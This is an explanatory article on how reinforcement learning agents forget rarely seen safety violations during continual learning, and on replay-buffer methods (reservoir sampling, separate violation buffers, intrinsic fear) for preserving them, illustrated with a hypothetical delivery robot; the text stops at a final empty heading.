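# Replay of rare safety violations in continual reinforcement learning

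## How does an agent forget a danger it has learned to avoid?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. An agent that learns several jobs in turn may learn to avoid a danger on the first job, then lose that habit while it trains on later jobs where the danger never comes up. Violation replay is a group of methods that address this problem by mixing records or imitations of the early accidents into the later training.

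### Rewards, costs and tasks

At each step, a reinforcement learning agent observes the state of its surroundings (for a robot, its position and sensor readings), chooses an action, and receives a numerical reward and the next state. Its policy gives the probability of choosing each available action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to collect as much reward as possible over time. Many methods do this with a value function, which estimates the total future reward the agent can expect from a given state if it follows its policy. A Q-function gives the same kind of estimate for taking a particular action in a given state. An agent that acts on its Q-function takes the action with the highest estimate, so an error in the estimates can lead it to choose a bad action.

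Reward alone is a clumsy way to express safety, because enough fast deliveries can outweigh a broken wheel. Researchers therefore often add a second number, the cost, which marks how far a step breaks a safety rule. The usual formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), in which the agent maximises reward while its expected total cost stays under a limit. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, write it as

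$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d .$$

Here π is the policy, and r and c are the reward and cost of taking action a in state s at step t. The limit on the cost is d, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less. A problem can have several costs, each with its own limit. Because the limit applies to an average, a policy that satisfies it can still lead to occasional accidents.

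A transition records the state, action, reward, cost and next state of one step. A violation is a transition whose cost shows that the agent broke a safety constraint. Earlier steps usually lead up to a violation. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) uses the term "danger state" for a state only a few steps from a catastrophe.

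In continual reinforcement learning, an agent learns a sequence of tasks and should stay competent on the earlier ones. Forgetting is the loss of performance or safety on an earlier task caused by training on later ones. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a common measure, which compares the agent's score on task i right after learning it, p<sub>i,i</sub>, with its score on the same task after the last of N tasks, p<sub>N,i</sub>.

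$$FG_i=\max(p_{i,i}-p_{N,i},\,0)$$

Forgetting is normally scored by reward or success rate. A robot that still delivers its parcels but falls down the stairs more often than before could therefore show no forgetting. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) set two requirements for every earlier task. The current policy's reward must be within a small tolerance of what the agent earned when it learned the task, and every safety cost must still be under its limit.

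Some changes of behaviour only look like forgetting. If builders wall off a stairwell, a robot that stops steering around it has adapted correctly. Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting is Everywhere*, distinguish such justified updates from a real loss of information. They also note that a learner can lose relevant knowledge with no immediate change in performance. That case matters most for safety because nobody notices the loss until the danger returns.

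A replay buffer stores past transitions, and the training procedure draws its batches from them. Off-policy algorithms use one because they can learn from experience that older versions of the policy gathered. On-policy algorithms learn only from what the current policy has just done, and then discard it. The simplest replay buffer is first-in-first-out, so once it is full, each new transition replaces the oldest one.

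### A robot and a stairwell

Suppose a delivery robot learns ten tasks in sequence, for 1,000,000 steps each. Each task is a different building, and only the building in task 1 has an open stairwell. Of the million transitions from that building, 1,000 (0.1%) are violations, in which a wheel goes over the edge of the stairwell. The robot's long-term buffer, the memory it carries from one building to the next, holds 10,000 transitions, or 1% of those from a single task.

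The robot is invented, but its number of tasks, task length and buffer size are typical of published experiments. *Continual World* (Wołczyk, Pascanu and Kuciński, 2021) introduced a widely used benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks, and *Trust Region Continual Learning as an Implicit Meta-Learner* (2026) uses its ten-task version, which includes skills such as closing a window. Coursey and colleagues change the task every 1,000,000 steps in two of their three benchmarks. *CRoSS* (2026), a suite of simulated robot tasks, includes tests with buffer capacities of 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000. Larger buffers maintained performance slightly longer over the sequence, but it declined at every size. These tests measured reward and did not count accidents.

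### The loop

At the start of task 1, the robot has learned nothing about stairs. This kind of agent can learn that an action is bad only by trying it or a similar action, so the robot goes over the edge. The buffer stores each violation, and training on it raises the predicted cost, or lowers the predicted value, of rolling forward at the top of the stairs. After enough violations, the policy turns the robot away.

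Once an agent has learned to avoid a danger, it collects few new examples of it. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) trained an agent on the video game Pong with one region of the screen declared off limits. Early on, about one observation in 166 was a catastrophe by their definition. After some 200,000 frames, when the agent had learned to keep out of the region, the rate was around one in 100,000.

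From here on, almost all the robot's new transitions are safe, and they fill the buffer. A first-in-first-out buffer eventually discards the violations. Keeping all the data only slows the forgetting. Lipton and colleagues argue that states the policy no longer visits shrink towards a vanishing share of the training data, whether it comes from fresh experience, a trailing window or a uniform sample of the entire past. Task 2 then takes place in a building without stairs, and the robot's network keeps changing to suit corridors, lifts and doors. No batch includes data that would preserve the old estimate for the top of the stairs. When the robot returns to the first building, it may treat the edge as ordinary floor.

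Several experiments show parts of this loop within a single task. *Event Tables for Efficient Experience Replay* (2022) describes agents on a grid-world obstacle course with penalty spikes near the start. Training always began in the same corner, and every 20 epochs the researchers tested the agent from a slightly different square. Agents with ordinary buffers learned to finish from there at first but later lost the ability. The paper hypothesizes that the buffer came to hold mostly routes that already avoided the spikes, so the estimates for neighbouring squares decayed. *Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning* (2018) reports an agent that still crashed periodically after hundreds of millions of training steps, and tentatively attributes this to the same cause. It suggests that as the policy improves, crashes become rare and the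 agent starts to forget them.

Within one task, an agent that forgets a danger can relearn it by having an accident, which adds new violations to its data. Lipton and colleagues ask readers to imagine a self-driving car that must hit a few pedestrians from time to time to remember that it should not. The ten-task robot doesn't get even this correction, because it encounters no stairwell for 9,000,000 steps. It has no falls to remind it of the danger, and its operators see no rise in safety cost to alert them that anything is wrong.

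The clearest measurement across two tasks comes from *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026). An agent learned to cross a small frozen lake, represented as a grid, without falling into holes, and then trained in the ordinary way on a second lake with the holes in other places. Back on the first lake, the share of episodes without a fall dropped from 100% to 10%, averaged over ten runs, even though the network's input identified the lake. The policy was less damaged than this drop suggests. The agent still preferred a safe move in 88% of the states where a wrong one was possible, but a single bad choice on its route is enough to cause a fall. In a second environment, where the agent gathers apples and must avoid poisoned ones, the policy was also wrong in an average of 7% of risky states, yet every episode stayed safe. Presumably those states lay off the agent's usual path, so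 ordinary testing would miss the errors.

In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) taught agents to park a simulated car in four kinds of space, training for 500,000 steps on each. An on-policy agent lost the ability to park in perpendicular spaces as soon as it moved on to diagonal ones. An off-policy agent with a buffer of 1,000,000 transitions kept the skill until about step 1,250,000, by which point the buffer had discarded roughly half of the perpendicular-parking data. When the team shuffled the four tasks together, every agent did about as well on each task as agents trained on that task alone, so the networks had room for all four. The experiment measured parking success, not safety, but it strongly suggests that the agents forgot because they had too little old data to train on.

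### Why a lookup table would not forget

If the robot stored its estimates in a table, with one entry for each combination of state and action, training on a corridor in building 4 would change the entries for that corridor and leave those for the stairwell unchanged, however long the training lasted. As Lipton and colleagues point out, an agent in the tabular setting therefore never forgets what it has learned about its environment, even as its policy changes.

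Tables are hopeless for a robot with a camera, because there are far too many states to list. A neural network replaces the table with a formula whose adjustable numbers, the weights, serve all states at once. Lan, Vasan and Mahmood (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Forgetting with Elephant Activation Functions*, set out what follows. Let f be the network's output, w its weights, L the training error and α the size of a training step. One step of training on input x<sub>t</sub> changes the output at some other input x by approximately

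$$f_{w'}(x)-f_{w}(x)\approx-\alpha\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial f}\,\big\langle\nabla_{w}f_{w}(x),\,\nabla_{w}f_{w}(x_t)\big\rangle .$$

The term in angle brackets measures how far the two inputs depend on the same weights. In a table they share none, so the term is zero and the estimate for x does not change. In a network the term is generally not zero, so each batch of corridor data slightly changes the stairwell estimate. Over millions of batches with no stairwell data to correct it, the estimate can move far from what the agent learned.

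The overlap is also the reason to use a network instead of a table. It lets a robot that has fallen down one staircase be wary of another it has never seen, whereas with a table the robot would have to learn about each one separately. Lan and colleagues therefore aim for overlap between similar inputs and very little between dissimilar ones. They also treat forgetting as a problem within single tasks, because an agent's data change whenever its policy does.

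A table can also forget, because later training can overwrite its entries. Graham (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, trained table-based agents to find short routes through one graph and then another, and found that forgetting varied a great deal from trial to trial. If building 4 had a landing that looked the same to the robot as the top of the stairs, but with solid floor beyond, training there would overwrite the warning in a table too. But the stairwell occurs in only one building, in a state the robot can tell apart from all the others, so a table keeps the warning.

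### Why a large penalty does not help

One response is to increase the penalty for an accident. In a CMDP this usually means subtracting the cost from the reward with a weight λ, so that the agent trains on r − λc instead of r. If λ is high enough, no number of parcels makes up for a fall.

λ affects training only through transitions that carry a cost. On a safe step c is zero, so λc is zero whatever the value of λ. Once the violations have left the training data, a penalty of 10 and a penalty of 10,000 produce identical batches. Lipton and colleagues note that in deep Q-networks, which learn a Q-function from a replay buffer, the updated Q-function no longer discourages a return to catastrophic states after the catastrophic episodes drop out of the buffer. A larger penalty may have a stronger effect at first and so take longer to forget, but nothing in the remaining data reinforces it.

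Saunders and colleagues tried a large penalty in Pong, well above the maximum reward for an episode, but the agent never entirely stopped entering the forbidden region. To find the cause, they took an agent that had mastered the game under the same kind of penalty and removed the randomness from its choices. It attempted the forbidden move 0.079 times per episode while its weights kept training, and never when they were frozen. The learned policy was therefore sound, but continued training kept degrading it.

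Some algorithms make the problem worse by adjusting λ as they learn. In the standard scheme that Kushwaha and colleagues describe, λ rises when total cost is over the limit and falls when it is under. If the delivery robot carries one λ from task to task, λ will fall while the robot works in the nine buildings without a stairwell, and the penalty will have shrunk by the time the stairs reappear.

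### Three kinds of remedy

Researchers usually sort the remedies for forgetting into three families. Weight-penalty methods, of which elastic weight consolidation is the best known, estimate which weights the earlier tasks relied on and penalise changes to them. This penalty raised the share of safe episodes on the first frozen lake from 10% to 60%. Expansion methods add new parts to the network for new tasks, so that later training is less likely to change the old ones. Replay leaves the network and the training rule largely unchanged and puts old transitions back into the training batches, so that the stairwell again contributes to the error that training reduces.

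Nolle and colleagues caution that stored transitions come from outdated policies and may steer an on-policy algorithm in the wrong direction, so most replay methods build on off-policy algorithms. The delivery robot uses an off-policy algorithm, so it can learn from a fall that happened 9,000,000 steps ago, as long as some of its 1,000 violations are still among the 10,000 transitions in the buffer.

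## How fast do violations disappear from an ordinary replay buffer?

A buffer with 10,000 slots and an ordinary storage rule loses nearly all of the delivery robot's 1,000 violations. The speed depends on which transition the buffer discards when a new one arrives. A first-in-first-out buffer has lost every violation by 1% of the way through task 2. Reservoir sampling, which gives every transition seen so far the same chance of being in the buffer, loses violations gradually and leaves about one after ten tasks.

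### First-in-first-out

A first-in-first-out buffer of 10,000 holds only the latest 10,000 transitions, so after 10,000 steps in the second building it contains nothing from the first. The violations have probably gone earlier, because the robot falls mostly at the start of task 1. Suppose that by the end of the task it falls at the rate Saunders and colleagues measured late in their Pong experiment, about once in 100,000 steps. Its last 10,000 transitions in the first building then contain 0.1 violations on average, and about nine robots in ten leave with none in the buffer.

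A larger buffer only delays the loss. With 1,000,000 slots, the robot would keep some data from the first building until the end of task 2, with eight tasks left.

Isele and Cosgun (2018), in *Selective Experience Replay for Lifelong Learning*, measured the effect on a simulated car that had to decide when to enter an intersection. The car learned five kinds of intersection in turn, with 10,000 training experiences on each. With an unlimited buffer, it resisted forgetting. With a first-in-first-out buffer of 1,000 experiences, training on a six-lane crossing lowered its success rate on all three single-lane tasks. Both collisions and timeouts counted as failures, so the result does not show how much of the drop came from collisions.

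### Reservoir sampling

The standard alternative comes from a problem with magnetic tape. Vitter (1985), in *Random Sampling with a Reservoir*, wanted a random sample of the records on a tape of unknown length, in a single pass. A continual agent is in the same position, since it does not know how many transitions are still to come. The simplest method, which Vitter credits to Alan Waterman, works as follows for a buffer of B slots:

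1. Store the first B transitions.
2. When transition number t arrives, with t greater than B, pick a whole number at random from 1 to t.
3. If the number is B or less, put the new transition in the slot with that number and discard the one that was there. Otherwise, discard the new transition.

A new transition thus enters the buffer with probability B/t and replaces a stored one at random. The result is a simple guarantee. After t transitions, each of them, old or new, is in the buffer with probability

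$$P(\text{stored after } t \text{ transitions})=\min\!\Big(1,\frac{B}{t}\Big).$$

If the guarantee held at step t − 1, each old transition was in the buffer with probability B/(t − 1). A stored transition drops out only if the random number matches its slot, which has probability 1/t, so it stays with probability (t − 1)/t. The product of B/(t − 1) and (t − 1)/t is B/t, so the guarantee also holds at step t.

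In a second version, Isele and Cosgun give each transition a random number as it arrives and keep the B transitions with the highest numbers. *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues, 2018) does the same with numbers between 0 and 1, keeping transitions above a threshold that starts at 0 and rises once the buffer is full, so that the amount stored stays constant. By the end of the robot's tenth task, the threshold would be about 0.999. The severity of a fall has no effect on the number it receives.

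The robot has seen 10,000,000 transitions by then, so each one is in the buffer with probability 10,000/10,000,000, or 1 in 1,000. Of the 1,000 violations, one survives on average. The chance that none survives is very close to

$$\Big(1-\frac{B}{t}\Big)^{1000}=0.999^{1000}\approx 0.37 .$$

| End of task | Chance that a given transition is stored | Violations stored, on average | Chance that none is left |
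|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10 | under 0.01% |
| 2 | 1 in 200 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 5 | 1 in 500 | 2 | 14% |
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 20 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.5 | 61% |

The buffer cannot recover its last violation after discarding it. A reservoir of about 46,000 slots would reduce the chance of having no violations left after ten tasks to 1%. The reservoir would need 1,000,000 slots to keep 100 violations on average.

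A buffer is more likely to end up with no violations if it stores experience in longer pieces. Rolnick and colleagues keep or discard whole segments of an episode because their training method needs consecutive steps. If the robot's violations came in pairs, with both in the same segment, the buffer would still hold one violation on average after ten tasks. But it would be drawing from 500 pairs instead of 1,000 separate events, so the chance of having none would rise from 37% to 61%.

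The same arithmetic appears in work on image classifiers that learn new classes over time. *Rethinking Experience Replay* (Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues, 2020) gives the chance that a random sample of B items from C equally common classes misses a particular class as (1 − 1/C)<sup>B</sup>. When the sample has as many items as there are classes, this chance tends to about 0.367 as the number of classes grows, matching the robot's 37%. In the experiments in *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning* (Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2019), reservoir sampling worked best across the benchmarks until the memory held fewer than about three examples per class, when it often lost some of the earlier classes altogether. The robot's average falls below three violations during task 4.

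Those classes were equally common, but violations are much rarer than other transitions. *Gradient based sample selection for online continual learning* (2019) describes streams in which one task supplied 2,000 samples and each of the others 200. Reservoir sampling led to very low accuracy on the under-represented tasks. The robot's imbalance is much larger, with 9,999 other transitions for every violation.

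### Why equal quotas per task do not help

Giving each task an equal part of the buffer would not increase the expected number of violations stored, because the tasks are equally long and the reservoir already gives each building about 1,000 slots. With equal parts, the robot would fill the first building's 1,000 slots with a random sample of the 1,000,000 transitions from task 1. Each violation would still have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being stored, and the expected number stored would still be one.

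Quotas do help when later tasks are longer. If each of the nine other buildings took 10,000,000 steps, a plain reservoir would end with 0.11 violations on average, while the quota would still preserve one. Isele and Cosgun tested a similar case without quotas, training the car on 2,000 transitions from the right-turn task and then on 25,000 from the six-lane crossing. Their random sample gave more variable results on the right turns, which they attributed to chance in which transitions the buffer had kept. But a quota for task 1 protects that task's data as a whole, not violations in particular, and 99.9% of the data is safe driving.

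The number of violations stored also depends on how the robot fills each quota. If it kept only the last 1,000 transitions from each building, it would store its safest behaviour, and at the late Pong rate it would have an average of 0.01 violations from task 1.

When memory was tiny, Chaudhry and colleagues got the best results from rules that kept the same number of examples from every class. The equivalent for the robot is to reserve a fixed share of the buffer for violations, whichever building they come from.

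### From the buffer to the batch

Suppose that, by luck, the robot still has one violation among its 10,000 stored transitions. If each training batch is 256 transitions drawn uniformly, the violation appears in about 2.6% of batches, or once in 39 updates. Many agents also reserve part of the batch for new experience. Rolnick and colleagues usually train on half new and half replayed data, and with that split the robot's violation would appear once in 78 updates.

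Once in 39 updates may not sound rare. With one update per step, the robot would train on this violation more than 25,000 times during a single task. The trouble is how little it weighs against everything else. Let p be the share of violations in the buffer. The average loss, or training error, under uniform sampling is then

$$L_{\text{uniform}}=(1-p)\,L_{\text{safe}}+p\,L_{\text{violation}},$$

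where L<sub>safe</sub> is the average loss on safe transitions and L<sub>violation</sub> the average loss on violations. For the robot, p is 1/10,000.

Suppose the true future cost of rolling over the edge is 10, and the network predicts it correctly. Its average squared error on safe transitions is 0.50. Now suppose a change to the weights slightly improves the corridor estimates, lowering the safe error to 0.48, but also lowers the predicted cost of the fall to 0. The squared error on the violation rises from 0 to 100, which adds only 0.01 to the average. The total loss, which training minimizes, still falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

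A network with enough capacity could in principle fit both kinds of data, and p would then affect only how quickly it got there. A continual agent never settles, however, because each new building brings data that shift the shared weights. A rough model shows what p does in that case. Suppose safe batches push the stairwell estimate off by an amount δ at every update, while replay of the violation pulls it back by κpe, where e is the current error and κ depends on the network and the size of the training step. The two forces balance when

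$$e=\frac{\delta}{\kappa p}.$$

In this model, the error at the stairwell is inversely proportional to p, the share of violations, so increasing p a thousandfold would cut the error a thousandfold. In practice, drift is not steady and errors have limits, so the formula is useful for predicting the direction of the change in error but not its size.

Repeating one record also teaches the network little about the rest of the hazard. Buzzega and colleagues estimate that in one setting, with a buffer of 500 images, an item stored early is replayed about 5,000 times. They warn that the network may overfit to the stored items instead of learning the general pattern. The robot's surviving record shows one approach to the stairs, perhaps from the left at low speed, so the buffer has no example of an approach from the right.

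### A buffer reserved for violations

If the robot sets aside 1,000 of its 10,000 slots as a violation buffer, it can keep all 1,000 falls, though storing the steps that led up to them would take more slots. If it also draws 10% of each batch from this buffer, each batch contains about 26 violations, and p in the loss rises from 0.0001 to 0.1. The weight change that looked like an improvement would now raise the loss from 0.45 to more than 10, so training would push the weights away from it.

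Each violation still appears only once in about 39 updates, as often as the lone survivor did, but there are now 1,000 of them, covering many approaches to the stairs. Since violations fill a tenth of the slots, even a uniform draw from all 10,000 would supply them at the 10% rate. The gain in this example therefore comes entirely from what the buffer keeps. Keeping the violations reduces the number of safe transitions from about 10,000 to 9,000.

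Several systems for learning a single task split their memory in this way. *Look Before You Leap* (2021), which describes an agent that learns safety from human intervention, recommends separating safe from unsafe samples and drawing the unsafe ones more often. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, use two buffers to train a network that predicts whether a simulated four-legged robot is about to fail. They draw only 20% of each batch from the safe buffer, arguing that without a fixed share of unsafe data the predictor would forget earlier kinds of failure. Their robot failed less often under disturbances than the versions they compared it with, but they compared whole controllers, which does not isolate the effect of the two buffers.

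### What uniform sampling gets right

A reservoir is a uniform random sample of the agent's history, so the average loss on a uniform batch from it is an unbiased estimate of the average loss over everything the agent has experienced. The method needs no task boundaries, cost signal or judgement about what is important. A small sample is enough for common experience. Rolnick and colleagues trained an agent on a repeating cycle of three simulated tasks for 900 million frames. On one task, the average score over training was 18.0 without replay, 31.4 with a buffer that could hold half of all frames, and 30.3 with a buffer that could hold about one frame in 200. These scores measure reward in situations the agent met repeatedly.

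A fair sample of all past experience needs to be supplemented with recent data. In task 10, only about one new transition in 1,000 enters the robot's reservoir, which is too few to learn a new building from. Isele and Cosgun therefore keep a small first-in-first-out buffer alongside the long-term one. They found that training from long-term memory alone worked acceptably but less well. The replay agent that Coursey and colleagues tested also has short-term and long-term buffers.

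Uniform sampling also preserves how often an action leads to harm. If the robot slips over the edge on 2% of its passes along a wet strip of floor, about 2% of the passes in a large enough reservoir end in a fall. A buffer that keeps every fall but few safe passes makes the strip look far more dangerous than it is, unless training corrects for the bias.

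## Which dangerous experiences should be kept?

A violation buffer with 1,000 slots can hold all 1,000 of the delivery robot's falls if it stores only the step on which a wheel goes over the edge. If it also stores the 20 steps before each fall, each fall takes 21 slots and only 47 fit. The designer therefore has to choose how much of each accident to keep and which accidents to drop.

*Experience Selection in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Control* (de Bruin, Kober and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes choosing which experiences to keep from choosing which to train on next. Drawing a batch depends on what the agent can learn from a transition now, and a poor draw does little harm because the transitions left out stay in the buffer. The decision to discard a transition has to account for what the agent may need much later, since a robot that discards its data from a fall can recover it only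 by falling again.

### Four storage rules at an intersection

Isele and Cosgun compared four storage rules on the sequence of five intersections where their first-in-first-out buffer of 1,000 experiences had failed. Under each rule, the long-term memory gives every transition a score and, once full, discards the one with the lowest score. The surprise score is the size of the error in the Q-function's prediction,

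$$\big|\,r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\,\big| ,$$

and the coverage score is minus the number of stored transitions that lie within a fixed distance of the new one, so that transitions from crowded regions go first.

| Rule | What scores highly | Five intersections | Grid world with four rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | A large prediction error | Forgot earlier tasks | Poor |
| Reward | A large total future reward or loss | Forgot earlier tasks | Poor |
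| Distribution matching | A random number, as in a reservoir | Kept earlier tasks | Best of the four |
| Coverage | Few neighbours in memory | Kept earlier tasks, slightly less stable | Kept some performance |

The most useful result for safety is that surprise is a poor criterion for choosing which experiences to keep, even though it seems like a good reason to remember an accident. Isele and Cosgun explain that a large error marks what the network has not yet learned, whereas a memory meant to prevent forgetting should hold what it has learned. Once the robot predicts a fall correctly, the fall's score drops, while a corridor where people step out at random keeps producing errors indefinitely. If the memory scores each transition only once, on arrival, the first falls score highly, but so does almost every other transition, because the network is still untrained.

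De Bruin and colleagues add that the score depends on the network the memory is supposed to protect. The buffer overwrites samples from regions the network predicts well, so those samples are gone if the predictions later get worse. Sensor noise also raises the error, so the buffer may end up with the noisiest records. Cost has neither problem because it comes from the environment, and a fall has the same cost in task 10 as in task 1.

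Isele and Cosgun attribute the failure of the reward rule to credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier actions led to an outcome. A memory that holds only the rewarding moments has no record of how the car reached them. A memory that holds only violations has the same problem.

Distribution matching and coverage did about equally well when every task had the same amount of training. When 2,000 steps on right turns were followed by 25,000 on the six-lane crossing, they still did equally well on the crossing, but coverage kept the better performance on right turns because it had stored more experiences from that task. A random sample gives right turns about 7% of the memory, their share of the 27,000 steps, while coverage spreads the memory over different situations however long the car spent in each.

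This is the published test of storage rules that comes closest to the problem of rare violations, because the important experience is brief and comes early, before a long stretch of unrelated training. But its ratio of 1 to 12.5 is much less extreme than the robot's one violation for every 9,999 other transitions, and the scores again do not separate out collisions.

Coverage would also work poorly for a hazard that takes up little space. Suppose the ten buildings have 2,000 square metres of floor each and the landing at the top of the stairs has two. If the robot spreads 10,000 slots evenly over the floor, the landing gets one, the same as the reservoir's average of one surviving violation. A fall might get extra slots if the robot's tilt makes it unlike anything else in memory, but that depends on how the designer measures distance. Isele and Cosgun suspect that a poor distance measure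 explains why coverage did worse than usual on handwritten digit recognition.

### When variety helps and when it hurts

De Bruin and colleagues studied the contents of the buffer in single control tasks, and their results are a warning against storing variety for its own sake. In one task, a motor too weak to lift a pendulum directly has to swing it back and forth until it stands upright. The agent first learned to swing up in both directions, either of which works, and then settled on one as its exploration declined. Its first-in-first-out buffer of 10,000 experiences covered only the last 50 episodes, so it filled up with the preferred direction, and the policy lost the other one. After the preference had flipped a few times, training became unstable, and in the run they illustrate the agent could no longer balance the pendulum at all. An agent that kept all 400,000 experiences and sampled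 those with large errors more often reliably found a nearly optimal policy.

In the other task, where the agent positions a steel ball by adjusting four electromagnets, the result reversed. Training on all the data limited final performance, and even much larger networks trained this way did worse than small ones trained on recent data. The forces on the ball change sharply with its position, so the network has to be very accurate in the states it visits, and fitting old data from other states reduces that accuracy.

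*Improved Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Through Distribution-based Experience Retention* (de Bruin, Kober and colleagues, 2016), an earlier paper from the same group, describes a rule that keeps the training data somewhere between what the current policy produces and an even spread. The group later found that measuring how densely the data covers each region takes too much computation for anything but small problems. As a proxy, they used the size of the random exploratory change to each action, and preferentially kept the transitions with the largest changes. This proxy could be a fallback for a robot without a cost signal, since a trained agent's accidents often follow an unusual action.

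These experiments measured control performance, so they do not show how many accidents a varied buffer prevents. But they suggest keeping more varied experience from parts of the task where mistakes have serious consequences, such as the landing, and using recent data for the corridors.

### The steps before the accident

The case for storing the run-up comes mainly from Lipton and colleagues, whose method, intrinsic fear, trains a second network to recognise danger states. They designed a small game, Adventure Seeker, to show the problem. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1, and each turn moves left or right by 0.01, plus random noise of about the same size. The reward equals the position, but a player who passes 1 falls off and the episode ends. Moving right below a certain threshold and left above it solves the game. A deep Q-network soon found a good policy, but with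 more training it ended up always moving right.

Intrinsic fear works as follows:

1. When a catastrophe happens, store the last k<sub>r</sub> states before it in a danger buffer. The number k<sub>r</sub> is the fear radius.
2. Store the earlier states of the episode in a safe buffer.
3. After every step, train the fear model F on a batch with half its states from the danger buffer, labelled 1, and half from the safe buffer, labelled 0. F(s) then estimates how likely state s is to lead to a catastrophe within k<sub>r</sub> steps.
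4. Subtract the estimate from the training target of the Q-function, with a weight λ:

$$y=r+\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-\lambda F(s') .$$

The danger buffer never discards anything, which is practical because catastrophes are rare. In Adventure Seeker, with a fear radius of 5 and λ = 40, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. The method also far outperformed the plain network on Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart.

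On three Atari games, with every lost life counted as a catastrophe, agents with intrinsic fear earned more reward than plain agents, but the effect on safety was mixed. They lost fewer lives than the plain agents in Asteroids and about as many in Seaquest, where Lipton and colleagues suggest the agent may have traded lives for points. Each agent learned a single game, so the experiments show that a protected danger buffer can stop repeated accidents within a task, but not whether it still does so after the agent has trained on other tasks.

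Lipton and colleagues also tried sampling the catastrophic states more often, without a fear model. This did no better than the plain network, and they concluded that the notion of a danger zone seems necessary. They give no figures for the comparison, so it is weak evidence about how much oversampling can achieve, though there is good reason to expect the result.

A Q-function learns about distant consequences one step at a time. The target for each state includes the estimate for the next state, so a fall first changes the estimate at the edge, then the estimate one step back, until the change reaches a place where the robot can still turn. This requires the transitions between that place and the edge. If the buffer holds only the last step of each fall, training keeps the estimate accurate at the edge, where it is too late to stop, while the estimates two metres back drift as training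 continues on corridor data.

### How long a run-up?

The run-up to an accident has to begin while the agent can still avoid it. Lipton and colleagues found this on Cart-Pole when they used a short fear radius. Some agents survived for millions of steps, but others kept dropping the pole. On the bad runs, the fear model predicted danger only in the five moves before a catastrophe, when no action could save the pole. They then widened the radius to 20. On the more successful runs, the model often gave values between 0.1 and 0.5, and they suspect that these intermediate values taught the agent more than a sudden jump would.

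The physics of the task can often be used to choose how many steps before a violation to keep. *Look Before You Leap* includes two versions of a game in which a puck has to reach a target without entering a forbidden area. In the sluggish version, the puck's top speed is 0.025 per step and it can change speed by only 0.002 per step, so it needs 13 steps to stop from top speed. In the agile version, it can stop in one. To catch dangerous moves in advance, the researchers looked ten steps ahead in the sluggish version and one in the agile version.

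If the delivery robot acts ten times a second and needs one second to brake, a run-up of 20 steps starts ten steps before the point of no return. The run-up therefore includes some examples in which the robot could still have turned away in time.

A longer run-up takes up more memory and can also make the agent too cautious. Lipton and colleagues prove a bound on the lost reward. Let η be the average reward per step, with rewards between 0 and 1, and let ε be the share of time that the best policy π* spends in the danger zone. A policy that is optimal under the fear penalty, π̃, then satisfies

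$$\eta(\tilde{\pi})\;\ge\;\eta(\pi^{*})-\lambda\varepsilon .$$

If the best route past the stairs spends 2% of its steps in the danger zone, a λ of 0.5 lowers average reward by at most 0.01. With the λ of 40 used in Adventure Seeker, the bound allows a loss of 0.8, so it guarantees almost nothing. Widening the radius raises ε, the fraction of steps the route spends in the danger zone.

### Safe passes through dangerous places

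A fear model trained only on the danger buffer would fail, because it could fit the data perfectly by outputting 1 for every state. Training it on the safe buffer as well prevents this.

Equal sampling still exaggerates the danger. Suppose the robot used intrinsic fear in the first building with a radius of 5, so that its 1,000 falls gave 5,000 danger states and left about 995,000 safe ones. Each danger state would have 199 times the weight of a safe one in training. At a spot on the landing where 1 visit in 100 leads to a fall within five steps, the model's estimate would approach 199/(199 + 99), or 0.67, instead of 0.01. That estimate may be acceptable as a warning, but not as a probability. If the safe buffer held no visits to that spot, the estimate would approach 1.

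The ordinary part of the memory supplies few of these contrasting cases. After ten tasks, its 9,000 slots hold about 900 transitions from the first building. If the robot spent 1% of its time there on the landing by the stairs, only about nine of those transitions show it. To teach the robot to tell a safe crossing from a dangerous one, a designer has to store some safe crossings on purpose.

### Buffers split by safety

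Few experiments isolate the effect of splitting the memory into safe and unsafe parts. In *Look Before You Leap*, for example, the agent draws equal numbers of transitions from the two parts and gives the oversampled ones less weight to correct for the distortion. But a separate network, trained on human judgements, also replaces dangerous actions with safe ones.

The researchers gave the same split buffer to a rival agent, adapted from the human-intervention method of Saunders and colleagues, and it had far fewer accidents than a baseline without safety measures. They credit the split, but the rival also blocked and replaced dangerous actions, which the baseline did not. They also never tested either agent with an undivided buffer, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from splitting it.

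Kang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *ECSAS*, train simulated traffic to collide with a self-driving car in order to find dangerous test cases. They store episodes with a collision in one buffer and all other episodes in another, and draw half of each batch of 50 from each buffer. The collision rate fell when they removed this arrangement and left the rest of the system unchanged, so the split helped the agent learn from rare events. This doesn't show that a split buffer prevents forgetting, because an agent that seeks collisions keeps producing new ones, while a safe agent stops producing them.

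### Only the worst moments?

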